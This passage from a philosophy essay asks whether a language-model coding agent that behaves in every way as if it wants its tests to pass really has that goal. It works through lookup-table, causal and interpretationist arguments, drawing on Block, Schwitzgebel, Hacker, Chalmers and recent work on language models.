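Here x serves as the goal and y as the beliefs. The definition avoids the circularity because it uses neither word. But it requires M to contain two states with separate functions, which D does not guarantee. A system might produce the same outputs without any division between a lasting state and one that changes with new information. If G requires this division, it requires more than D.

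A theorist could instead say that M has whichever set of attitudes best fits its whole profile, without asking what is inside M. Since more than one set fits D, she would need a rule for choosing among them, such as a preference for beliefs that evidence could change. Interpretationists rely on such rules.

Other dispositionalists keep mental terms in their analyses. In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie defends a "non-reductive" dispositionalism and regards behaviourism as a dead end because it tries to do without such terms. On a non-reductive view, M's goal could be its disposition to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. This is a coherent answer to Chisholm and Geach, but engineers who knew only D would still have to find out what M believes before they could identify its goal.

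### The lookup table

D may not settle which goals and beliefs M has, and Block describes a machine that casts doubt on whether D even guarantees that M has any. Programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's next sentence. It answers each later remark in the same way, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

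Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, but he claims that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only repeats what its programmers thought of in advance. He extends the example to a robot with a person's whole range of behaviour, assuming its senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

We don't need that assumption for a language model, since its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A model can also read only a limited number of tokens at once. Let T be a table that lists every text M's model could read, with the output the model would give for each (assuming that it always responds to the same text in the same way). If T replaced the model inside the program that runs M, the resulting agent would make the same edits and run the same commands, so it would have D. Yet it is hard to believe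 that it would want anything, since it would only look up entries and copy them out.

A common objection to Block's machine is that it would have nothing to say once the hour was up. Block replies that people can't keep up a conversation for ever either. The objection doesn't apply to T, because the program can consult T repeatedly, just as it did the model.

The table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even conversations of 20 tokens, barely a short question and answer, would need this many entries:

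50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A lookup table covering every 20-token text would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, or about a hundred trillion for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the machine's replies follow from what the other person has typed, so the table needs only one entry for each possible sequence of the other person's inputs. If the machine produced half of the 20 tokens, about 10⁴⁷ entries would be enough, or one for every thousand or so atoms in the Earth. But for texts of 1,000 tokens, which is short for a coding agent, the number of entries has about 4,700 digits.

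### Whether it matters that nobody could build the table

The table's size is irrelevant to the identity claim because the claim covers every possible system, even under different laws of nature. Block needs his machine to be possible only in this broad sense. He adds that matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, and then the machine's tapes could perhaps fit inside a human head.

The size of a table like T does matter to someone who makes a weaker claim. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who defend Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation. They argue that Turing needed to claim only that any machine in our world that does well in the test thinks, so a machine that could not exist in our world is no counterexample. The engineers are in a similar position, because M's weights fit on real computers and M therefore cannot be a table like T. The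 possibility of such tables gives the engineers no direct reason to doubt that M has a goal.

But they still have to explain why behaviour is a reliable sign of a goal in our world. Block considers the claim that a mental state and a behavioural capacity go together only by natural law. He sees three possibilities: the link is a basic law, which he thinks is obviously wrong; some mechanism explains it; or the state and the capacity are identical. If having a goal requires a certain inner organisation, and that organisation produces the behaviour, he would identify the goal with the organisation. The engineers could then infer G from D, but G and D would not be the same fact.

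Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources needed. Someone could amend the claim about goals in the same way, to say that having G is having D without relying on an astronomically large table. Block replies that adding such a condition concedes his point, because the condition is about what happens inside the system.

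### Whether the table is mindless

All this assumes that T has no goals. Block compares his machine with a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Jones might make a brilliant series of moves in pursuit of a plan he has never thought of. Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is not rich enough, though he admits that he cannot say much about what sufficiently rich processing would involve. He does not think it is unintelligent just because it echoes someone else, since it would be equally unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

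McDermott thinks people reach this verdict too quickly because they focus on the simple program that searches the table and ignore the table itself. If a computer program could model a human mind, another program could automatically turn it into a table by working out its answers in advance, just as programmers often store results to make software faster. McDermott argues that if we would grant mental states to the original program, we should also grant them to this optimised version.

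McDermott's argument is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the intuition about T, and it makes T a less certain case of D without G. But it does not show that T wants the tests to pass. Programmers usually expect an optimised program only to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, and whether it would also have the same goals is the question in dispute.

### The body run from Mars

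In Christopher Peacocke's example, a computer on Mars controls the movements of a human body that has no brain. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do for each combination of past history and present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a human being would. Peacocke says the body is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

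Byrne finds this debatable, and suspects that the Martians' evil intentions and the distance to Mars distort our judgement. He thinks our considered opinion of the body's mental life ought to be the same if the computer were the size of a brain and sat inside the skull. That seems right, but with those changes the example is very like a lookup table inside a head, so it adds little to the evidence Block's machine already provides against the sufficiency of D.

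If the Martians choose each movement as it happens, the goals behind the body's behaviour are theirs. Block compares his own machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. But a body that depends on constant instructions does not have the dispositions by itself. The system that has them includes the Martians and their goals, so this version is not a case of D without a goal behind it.

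### Dispositions to feel and to think

Schwitzgebel can treat many of these cases differently because he counts dispositions to feel and think, as well as to act, as part of an attitude. On his view, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste if she wears them. Having enough of this pattern, across a wide range of situations, is all there is to having the belief. He compares beliefs with personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but an alien with the same dispositions and a completely different brain would be just as extraverted.

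Schwitzgebel calls this view a form of superficialism. A superficialist about belief holds that whether someone has a belief depends only on fairly accessible facts, not on deeper ones such as the structure of the brain. For behaviourists, the accessible facts are those about actual and potential outward behaviour. Their view implies that a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted like a believer. Schwitzgebel also includes facts about conscious experiences and transitions between states of mind.

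A similar account of desire would easily accommodate the monk's case. He is disposed to think about the waves and to feel a pang when he does, so he fits much of the pattern, and his vow explains why he never shows the rest. Schwitzgebel says something similar about people whose paralysis excuses their lack of behaviour. If someone felt passionately confident of something but, for no reason, had no inclination to say it or act on it, he thinks our intuitions would diverge or collapse.

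T has D but presumably no experiences, and Schwitzgebel says that something with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer. T would fall short mainly for that reason. He defines cognitive dispositions by their connections with behaviour, experience and one another, and excludes low-level architecture from the surface. So looking up its answers would not by itself count against T, and would not matter if T somehow had the right feelings and changes of mind.

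If these answers are right, D is at most part of what fully having G involves, because D leaves out the feelings. Having a goal may still be the same fact as having certain dispositions, but those dispositions can't all be behavioural.

Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for systems whose consciousness is in doubt. A belief* requires the right dispositions to behave and to think, but no experiences. We could define "goal*" in the same way. The engineers would then have a much better chance of showing from D that M has the goal* than that it has the goal. Schwitzgebel expects people to forget the asterisk eventually and use "belief" to mean what "belief*" means now.

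### Whether the surface is enough

Schwitzgebel's main argument for defining belief by dispositions rather than inner architecture is practical. We ask what people believe because we care about what they would do, feel and infer. Suppose we reserved "belief" for creatures with our inner architecture and used "schmelief" for creatures with the same dispositions and a different architecture. We would soon want a word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, and that word would be more useful than the other two. He suggests that this shared property is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

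Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that Schwitzgebel's account leaves the interesting facts unexplained. They discuss a driver who has read an email saying that a bridge is out, sets off for the bridge anyway and remembers the email only when he gets there. For Schwitzgebel, there is no clear answer to whether the driver believed during the journey that the bridge was out, and once we have described the driver's dispositions there is nothing further to find out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, think that the driver had stored the belief but failed to access it. They think that different parts of the mind can have access to different stored beliefs.

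Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that we can test whether a belief is stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets can quickly agree that there are eight. If she has not stored the belief that there are fewer than 127, she has to infer it, which should take longer. But the time it takes to answer is outward behaviour, so a dispositionalist can count the delay as part of the person's profile. The experiment could still add a reason for the delay, and on that point Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum seem to have the stronger argument.

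However, explaining a pattern of dispositions does not by itself show that the attitude is something other than the pattern. Schwitzgebel has no objection to research on cognitive architecture, but regards it as the study of how humans or other particular animals have beliefs. A general account of belief also has to cover aliens and artificial systems, and he thinks it would be premature to rule them out as believers for being built differently.

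Bantegnie suggests two ways to judge whether a pattern of dispositions is a real kind of thing in nature. We can ask whether the dispositions occur together in a law-like way, or whether they have the same basis in everything that has them. If M and a human programmer both want the tests to pass, their dispositions almost certainly don't have the same basis, since M runs on numerical weights and the programmer on neurons. The dispositions might still occur together in a law-like way, but researchers would have to study many systems besides M to find out.

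## Whether a goal causes the behaviour it explains

When M corrects a faulty operator in a file, the natural explanation is that it wants the tests to pass. Many philosophers think that the goal in such an explanation is a cause, and that a disposition could not be one. If they are right, M's goal and its dispositions are two facts:

1. M's having G causes M to edit the file.
2. M's having D does not cause M to edit the file.
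3. If for M to have G were for M to have D, each would cause whatever the other caused.
4. Therefore, for M to have G is not for M to have D.

Line 3 applies Leibniz's law. This is probably the most common argument against identifying D with G, and it doesn't depend on cases like the lookup table. Even if no possible system could have D without G, the two would still differ in what they cause.

### The sleep-inducing power

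The usual argument for line 2 comes from Molière. In *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, and they applaud when he answers that it has a sleep-inducing power. The explanation "M edited the file because it is disposed to edit files" seems equally empty.

But D is a disposition to do whatever would lead to passing tests, not a disposition to edit files. A fairer explanation is therefore that M edited the file because it has D. This rules out some rival explanations, such as that M edits every file it opens, or that it would have changed this operator whatever the tests required. It is about as informative as saying that M wants the tests to pass.

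Even the answer that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so has some content. Stephen Mumford, whose theory Owens (2014) examines in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that the answer seems trivial only because the question assumes that opium makes people sleep. Someone who had only noticed that people slept after taking opium would learn that something about the opium was responsible, rather than coincidence or divine intervention.

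More importantly, a statement can be useless as an explanation and still name a real cause. If a dropped cigarette caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" describes the same causal connection as "the dropped cigarette caused the fire", though only the second would interest an investigator. We can't tell whether two statements describe the same thing by comparing what someone learns from them, so the joke about opium can't establish line 2.

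A better argument for line 2 is that D and the circumstance together entail the edit, and causes do not normally entail their effects. D includes the fact that M would correct this operator if it received this file and this failing test. Striking a match causes it to light, but we can conceive of striking it in just the same way without it lighting. Anyone who thinks D is a cause needs to say what state of M we are describing when we describe it by its effects, and that requires an account of how dispositions relate to the physical make-up of the things that have them.

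### Fragility and molecular structure

David Armstrong held that a glass's fragility is its molecular structure. Mumford defends a similar view by arguing that a glass's fragility is, by definition, whatever property of the glass causes it to break when struck. Scientists have found that this property is its molecular structure, so its fragility is its molecular structure. David Lewis argued in the same way that mental states are brain states.

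On this account, D causes M's edits, so line 2 is false. The causal argument then supports the opposite conclusion, because if G and D are both whatever inner state causes the edits, G and D are the same state.

Different structures can support the same disposition. A rubber band is elastic because of its polymer chains, and a metal rod because of its atomic lattice. If elasticity were identical to both structures, having polymer chains would be the same as having an atomic lattice, which it is not. Mumford responds by identifying only particular instances of a disposition with their structures, so that this band's elasticity is its having polymer chains and this rod's is its having a lattice.

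Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, argues that the problem also arises for single instances. Suppose a pill contains lethal doses of two poisons. We have no reason to identify its poisonousness with the presence of one poison rather than the other. If we identify it with the presence of both, then removing one would destroy the pill's poisonousness and replace it with a new poisonousness, even though the pill would be as deadly as before. Likewise, M's weights might contain two mechanisms, each enough on its own for M to repair a failing test.

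There is a simpler reason why D cannot be the fact that M has its particular weights. If an engineer swaps two hidden units in a neural network, along with all their connections, the weights are in a different order but the network still computes the same function. M could therefore have had slightly different weights and exactly the same D, since D is by definition a fact about what M would produce in each circumstance. M may still have its dispositions because of its weights.

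Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held instead that fragility is the higher-level property of having some property or other that makes a thing break when struck. The same account of elasticity easily covers both the rubber band and the metal rod, because each has some property that makes it spring back. The account also fits Helen Steward's objection to Mumford, reported by Owens, that the meaning of "fragile" seems to guarantee only that a fragile thing *has* a property that would cause it to break, not that fragility *is* that property. Mumford answers that "fragility" names the property that causes breaking under our laws of nature, so a vase that broke easily under different laws, because of a different structure, would not have the property we call fragility.

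If fragility is the higher-level property, it appears to cause nothing. The molecular structure is enough to make the glass break, and the further fact that the glass has some such structure has no additional effect. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted that dispositions are causally impotent. This account suits D well, since M and the lookup table T can share D while having almost nothing in common inside. The account also makes line 2 true.

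However, the same reasoning also counts against line 1. Suppose that wanting the tests to pass means having an inner state, of whatever kind, that leads one to work towards that outcome, given one's information. A human programmer and M could both want this, one with neurons and the other with weights. Wanting would then also be a higher-level property, and the neurons or weights would cause the behaviour. Line 1 withstands this reasoning only if G is itself one of the inner states that produce behaviour. Representationalists believe it is, but dispositionalists deny it, so the causal argument gives dispositionalists no independent reason to change their minds.

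Jackson, in later work with Philip Pettit, distinguished properties that produce an effect from those that are causally relevant because they ensure that something produces it. A catapult fires because its band is elastic, even if the band's polymer chains do the pulling, and any other elastic band would have worked. In this weaker sense G and D can both help to explain M's edit, so they no longer differ in a way that would show, by Leibniz's law, that they are distinct.

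The remaining account is that a disposition can be a basic property, with no structure underneath. An electron's charge seems to be like this. Mumford treats such cases as exceptions to his theory. Owens compares this to saying that the earth rests on a tower of turtles, but that the bottom turtle needs no support. If charge is a disposition and has effects, then some dispositions cause things. But D is not basic, since it depends on M's weights and on the program that runs the model. Someone who thinks that all properties are ultimately powers could say that D consists of many smaller powers, and that it causes the edit the way a crowd flattens grass, with each member treading on some of it.

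Owens argues that looking for a disposition's basis inside the object is often a mistake. Sugar dissolves in water partly because of the structure of sugar and partly because of the structure of water. But sugar's solubility in water and water's ability to dissolve sugar are the same disposition, so it can't be the structure of either. Owens accepts that a sugar cube in an otherwise empty universe would still be soluble, but says that this would be true partly because of what water is like in our world.

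D seems to support Owens's view, because whether an edit would tend to make the tests pass depends on the programming language as well as on M. If the language's maintainers redefined an operator, and nothing in M's context mentioned the change, M could write the same code as before and yet no longer have D. So D depends partly on things outside M, and if G is an inner cause, that is enough to make D and G different. A dispositionalist could avoid this conclusion by restricting D to the text that M would produce, but would then have to explain what makes all that text part of one goal.

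### Acting for one reason and not another

Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that goals are causes, though it is not obvious that they must be. Suppose M wants the tests to pass and also wants to please the operator, and it knows that correcting the faulty line would achieve both. It might still correct the line only because it wants the tests to pass. M has both goals and the edit serves both, so the difference between the goals seems to be that only one of them causes the edit.

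Owens denies that attitudes are inner causes but accepts that ascribing them can explain behaviour causally. We say, for example, that public confidence in the police tends to drop when there are fewer officers on the beat. This is a causal explanation, and a government could act on it, but nobody expects it to depend on an inner structure of public confidence. For Owens, ascribing attitudes to a person describes their overall pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. He identifies a whole set of attitudes with a whole set of dispositions, rather than matching each attitude with its own dispositions, so he would reject a direct identity between M's one goal and D.

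On this view, the causal argument fails under either reading of "causes". If the word means that an inner item produces the edit, line 1 is false. If it means only that mentioning a fact helps explain the edit causally, line 2 is false, because mentioning D helps too.

Owens objects to treating attitudes as inner causes partly because whether we have them would then depend on what neuroscience finds. We ordinarily assume that the same belief guides what a person does and what she says. Stephen Stich pointed out that a mind might instead keep "two sets of books", with one set of states behind speech and another behind other behaviour. If a belief had to be a single state that guided both, discovering that our minds work this way would show that we have no beliefs.

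There is some evidence that the reasons people give for their behaviour can differ from its causes. The psychologists Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo. Those who expected it to help took longer than usual to fall asleep, apparently because they felt as restless as ever despite the pill and concluded that their thoughts must be especially troubling. Those who expected it to make things worse blamed the pill for their restlessness and fell asleep sooner. Asked later to explain the change, both groups mentioned how troubling their thoughts had been but did not believe the pill had affected how they saw those thoughts.

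In another study, researchers tested a man whose two brain hemispheres no longer communicated. They showed a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, which controls speech. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. He explained that people use shovels to clean out chicken coops.

These cases count against a simple picture of beliefs as inner causes, but they also support Davidson. The man presumably did believe that shovels are useful for cleaning chicken coops, and that belief would have made sense of his choice. We reject his explanation because the belief played no part in producing the choice. If Owens is right that explanations by attitudes describe a pattern of dispositions, he still has to say why the man's explanation is wrong. He could answer that the man would have chosen the shovel even without the belief. That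 answer works here, but it is less reliable when a person has two motives, either of which would have been enough alone.

### What inner representations would explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that dispositions describe what a theory of attitudes should explain. In their example, a stored belief explains a forgetful driver's behaviour. An internal state could similarly explain M's dispositions. Fixing bugs and installing missing libraries are very different, and D does not explain why a single system should be disposed to do both. If M contains a state that represents the tests passing and helps to control everything M does, that state explains why the dispositions go together. It also explains why further training that altered the state might change them all at once.

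This is a good reason to look for such a state, but researchers who found one could describe it in two ways. The representation could be M's goal, or it could be the basis of the goal, as molecular structure is the basis of fragility on Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's account. The causal facts are the same on both descriptions.

Schwitzgebel would treat the representation as only a basis for the dispositions, since he thinks aliens with very different internal structures could share our attitudes. He can accept that humans get their dispositions by manipulating representations, but not that every creature must.

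He also doubts that attitudes match stored representations one to one. Someone who believes that her daughter is at school also believes that the girl is at a particular school and in a particular teacher's class. Her mind probably doesn't store each of these beliefs separately, and if it derives some from another, it is unclear which one it stores. Similarly, a representation in M might stand for the tests passing, a report with no failures, or a program returning zero. Representationalists can reply that only research can establish which of these M represents, and that the answer would identify M's goal more precisely. But if the research found nothing that corresponded neatly to any of them, representationalists, unlike Schwitzgebel, would have to conclude that M lacked the goal, however reliably it repaired the code.

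### One attitude and many inner states

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, goes further and argues that people can share an everyday attitude without sharing the inner states that cognitive science describes, and can share those inner states without sharing the attitude. His main example illustrates the first case. A café customer, Delia, warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that her coffee is very hot. She, Roger and the barista, Mo, all believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo mentally represents a French roast at 196°F, made from Guatemalan beans, while Roger doesn't know that there are kinds of coffee and thinks that any drinking vessel is a mug. Their dispositions also differ, since only Mo is likely to feel proud of the temperature, and only Roger is likely to conclude that every cup in the café is dangerous.

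Curry describes a woman, Ella, who feels no joy and says she wants to die. Brown takes her at her word and thinks she believes she ought to end her life. Jones is convinced that nobody ever believes this, and thinks she is confused about her own mind. Curry stipulates that both know all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well. He concludes that Ella has the belief for Brown but not for Jones. He compares her to the famous photograph of a dress that about 60% of people saw as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black.

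The café example is persuasive, but it shows only that a given belief is not the same kind of inner state in everyone. Delia's belief could still be a state of her brain, just as the elasticity of a particular rubber band could be its having polymer chains. The example of Ella would show more, because if the same dispositions can go with different attitudes, D does not settle whether M has G. But this depends on Jones's interpretation being no worse than Brown's, and one of them may be mistaken. Alternatively, since their interpretations make the same predictions, Jones and Brown may be describing the same facts with different ideas of what it takes to believe something.

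Curry's distinction is useful for the causal argument even if we reject the example of Ella. He allows that cognitive scientists may be right to posit inner states that produce behaviour, and that they may reasonably call some of them beliefs. The word "goal" could be ambiguous in the same way. If G in line 1 is such an inner state, the argument may succeed, but it shows only that D is not that inner state, as dispositionalists already think. To threaten their view, the argument would have to show that people are also referring to an inner cause when they ordinarily say that M wants the tests to pass.

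### Whether goals are states or dispositions at all

Hacker argues in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that believing is neither an inner state nor a pattern of dispositions, whereas representationalists and dispositionalists agree that an attitude is one or the other. By a mental state he means a state of consciousness, such as cheerfulness or anxiety, which can vary in intensity and stops during sleep. A belief does not stop during sleep, so on his account someone who learned twenty years ago that a friend had married can have believed it ever since without being in a mental state of believing it.

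Hacker writes only about belief, and this part of his argument does not apply to every goal. An intention to finish a novel persists through sleep, as a belief does. But "I've been wanting to see the sea all week" is ordinary English, unlike "I've been believing it all week", and a craving can be intense and fill a person's mind, as anxiety can. So by Hacker's tests some desires may be mental states, though intentions are not. His tests also do not count against representationalism, since a representation that guides M's edits need not be a state of consciousness.

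Several of Hacker's arguments against identifying attitudes with dispositions rest on the everyday use of "disposition" for traits such as irritability. In that sense nobody can have a disposition to meet a friend off today's 12.53 train, because dispositions are general. Philosophers who identify attitudes with dispositions use the word more broadly, so Hacker also considers tendencies and liabilities. He argues, for example, that "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction, whereas "I tend to act as if it were raining, but it isn't" is not. The same contrast holds for intentions, since "I intend to finish tonight, but I won't" sounds wrong and "I tend to finish things at night, but tonight I won't" does not. It doesn't hold for desires, because "I want the tests to pass, but they don't" is not contradictory.

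Another of his arguments is that a person who believes something is either right or wrong, while a person with a disposition need not be either. For a goal, the natural counterpart is success or failure. M could respond exactly as D leads us to expect and still not achieve its goal, because a faulty disk made the tests fail. This may look like a difference between G and D. But Hunter points out in *The Nature of Believing* that what a person believes can be true or false, while her believing it is neither. Similarly, M has failed to achieve the outcome it wants, but its wanting that outcome neither succeeds nor fails.

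Of Hacker's arguments, the one about the word "because" carries over best. A man may be disposed to go to the station because he believes that his friend is on the 12.53. Since the belief explains the disposition, Hacker concludes that the belief does not consist in being so disposed. Similarly, M is disposed to install missing libraries because it wants the tests to pass. The weakness is that the disposition to install libraries is only a small part of D, and a general pattern can explain one of its parts. For example, Kant took his daily walk at the same time every day because he was punctual in everything. To show that G is not D, we would need to know that M has the whole of D because it has G, and someone who identifies G with D will not grant that.

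Hunter agrees with Hacker that believing is not a disposition, and also denies that it is a cause. He compares believing to being in a place. A woman who travels to London can now walk along Regent Street, but she has gained an opportunity, not a new ability to walk. Believing something likewise gives a person reasons to use abilities she already has. Hunter treats desire differently, as lacking something one needs in order to be good in some way. On this account, a plant in a dark room wants light, and people act on their beliefs about what they want. This seems too far from what we mean by a goal, because a system can lack something it needs without the lack helping to explain anything it does.

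On Hunter's account of how beliefs show themselves in action, Tamar's walk to Covent Garden shows that she believes there is a tube station there only if she walks there for that reason. If the same is true of goals, M's edits show that it has G only if M makes them for the sake of passing tests, and D leaves purposes out by definition. This challenge to the claim that having D is the same fact as having G does not assume that goals are causes. A dispositionalist can answer that acting for the sake of an outcome consists in having further dispositions, such as stopping once the outcome has come about and changing course when a step doesn't help. D already includes these dispositions. The hardest case for this answer is still Davidson's, in which M has two goals, each enough to lead to the edit, but acts on only one of them.

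## A language model with all the dispositions of having a goal

Ines is an imaginary programmer who reads everything from a terminal and can act only by typing. She wants the tests to pass, and she never tires or gives up. If the engineers learn M's complete profile and find that M would type exactly what Ines would type in every circumstance, they know that M has D. Philosophers who write about language models would disagree about whether M also has G, partly because they have different links between behaviour and goals in mind.

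### Explaining behaviour well

For an interpretationist, M has the goal if and only if ascribing it explains M's behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three criteria for a good explanation. The hypothesis that a system has an attitude must be accurate, it must make predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and those predictions must be easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second criterion, because we can tell when the apple has this want only from its fall. By contrast, if a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can also predict that she won't want more after several cups.

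Ascribing G to M does well on all three criteria. An engineer who knows only that M wants the tests to pass can predict that it will install a missing library, whereas predicting this from the weights would take billions of multiplications. So an interpretationist would conclude that M has the goal, without needing to find a part of the network that corresponds to it. Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better methods for studying networks to undermine such conclusions, just as neuroscience doesn't stop us from explaining people's behaviour by what they want.

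They exclude ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, they say, the hypothesis that it is a lookup table would explain its behaviour better, because it predicts ELIZA's mistakes. But this reasoning doesn't exclude T, the enormous lookup table that gives all of M's outputs. T makes the same mistakes as M, and knowing that T is a table doesn't help anyone predict its next command without finding the right entry. By the three criteria, T would want the tests to pass. Anyone who is sure that T wants nothing should therefore reject the claim that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it explains its behaviour well.

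Lederman and Mahowald describe the link between having attitudes and behaving in ways that attitudes explain well in three ways. Their definition is a biconditional. They also write that there is no difference between asking whether attitudes explain a system's behaviour well and asking whether it has them, which suggests that the two are the same fact. Elsewhere they write that, for interpretationists, people have attitudes because attitudes explain enough of their behaviour, which suggests that the explanation's success grounds the attitudes. To conclude that M has G, an interpretationist needs only the claim that a good explanation is sufficient for having the goal.

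Even an interpretationist who claims an identity would identify G with the fact that the goal explains M's behaviour well, not with D. How well the goal explains it may depend on what other explanations are available. Creatures who could instantly calculate M's outputs from its weights might have no use for talk of goals, although M's dispositions would be the same. An interpretationist could avoid this by specifying whose abilities matter, but the account would then depend on something besides D.

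Lederman and Mahowald don't endorse interpretationism, but they have another argument for attitudes in language models. In one of their examples, a model apparently introduces "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre. On a standard theory, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, so if the new name refers to Robespierre, the model presumably had that intention. M might similarly invent a name for a bug and use it in later messages. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that we could instead revise the theory of naming or deny that the new names refer to anything, so they claim only that such cases provide some evidence of attitudes.

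### Inner representations and stable dispositions

In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act, so they study both.

Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers had also left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the network played equally well in those games.

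The evidence about action is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the most serious threat is instability, since a small change to a prompt can make a language model behave very differently. They find it natural to describe coding agents as having goals, because these agents divide a task into parts, write and debug code, and try again when a plan fails. But they mention three complications:

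- A user's prompt sets the agent's goal.
- Each session begins without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training may produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, as Raphaël Millière has argued.

The worry about instability doesn't apply to M, since D covers every prompt. Where the goal came from also seems a weak reason to doubt that M has it. Ines might want the tests to pass only because her manager asked her to fix them, but she would still want them to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein also see no obstacle to a human having beliefs and desires if their whole life consisted of text-based actions.

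Whether D is enough for M to have the goal therefore depends on the theory of desire. Interpretationists would say it is. Representationalists would also require a state that represents the tests passing and steers M's behaviour towards that outcome, so D would be at most a necessary condition. The Othello result doesn't demonstrate such a state, because a representation of where the pieces are is more like a belief than a desire.

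*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests using mutual information, a measure of how much we learn about one thing by knowing another, to tell beliefs from desires inside a network. A component counts as a belief if it has high mutual information with what the agent has observed. It counts as a desire if it is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the agent's actions. In M, a component that changed with each test report would be belief-like, and one that stayed the same through all the reports while shaping M's commands would be goal-like. It's less clear how to apply the test when the goal comes from the operator's first message, because M has read that message too. We would have to distinguish instructions from other observations before we could call the component independent of what M had observed.

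### Quasi-desires

David Chalmers has introduced the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire", which let us describe M without settling the dispute over desire. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, given an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Quasi-desire works in the same way. Interpretationists offer such a definition as a theory of real belief and desire, whereas Chalmers uses it only to say what his new terms mean.

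M therefore has the quasi-desire that the tests pass. Having a quasi-desire is, by definition, the same fact as being open to the right interpretation. But a definition can't show that M has a desire, and Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't think being open to interpretation is enough for belief. In the abstract of a 2026 Bay Area Science lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people talk to as "at least quasi-agents", which allows for real desires without claiming that there are any.

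Chalmers says that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has the quasi-desire to cross the floor it has mapped. Congdon objects that the term does little to identify what is special about language models, since even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, might have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He also argues that a quasi-belief is not much use as a psychological notion if a single prompt can reverse it, for example by telling a model to act as a villain. He suggests describing models as predicting and steering instead.

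The objection about prompts applies to many real models but not to M, which has D whatever the prompt. The objection that quasi-desires are too easy to have is stronger, but mainly against using them to answer questions about minds. Engineers can use quasi-desires to predict what M will do next without deciding whether a Roomba wants anything. Quasi-desires differ from Schwitzgebel's asterisked attitudes, which also require dispositions to think.

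### Behaviour as evidence

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much bolder conclusion from what looks like the same evidence. They argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge, and they start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. They then add principles that connect one mental feature to another. Part of the argument goes as follows:

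1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Anything that answers questions performs actions, because answering is a speech act.
3. Anything that performs actions has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. Therefore, ChatGPT has goals.

The argument adapts easily to M if we start from the observation that M repairs code. Someone who denies that M has goals may reply that this observation already describes M as an agent, whereas D mentions only the text that M would produce. Cappelen and Dever think we are entitled to such descriptions because people are very good at detecting minds. They would put our reliability well above 99%, and point out that hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for something with beliefs.

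Despite this confidence, they don't claim that behaviour constitutes having a mind, or even that it guarantees one. They call theirs "an argument from evidence, not an argument from metaphysics", and compare it with seeing Jones stand over a corpse with a knife in his hand. Jones could be innocent, but that possibility doesn't make it unreasonable to think he is the murderer. They also allow that a mindless system could function just as we do. So for them, even D would be strong evidence for G but not sufficient for it, and an argument that M lacked some feature that goals require could still defeat the conclusion.

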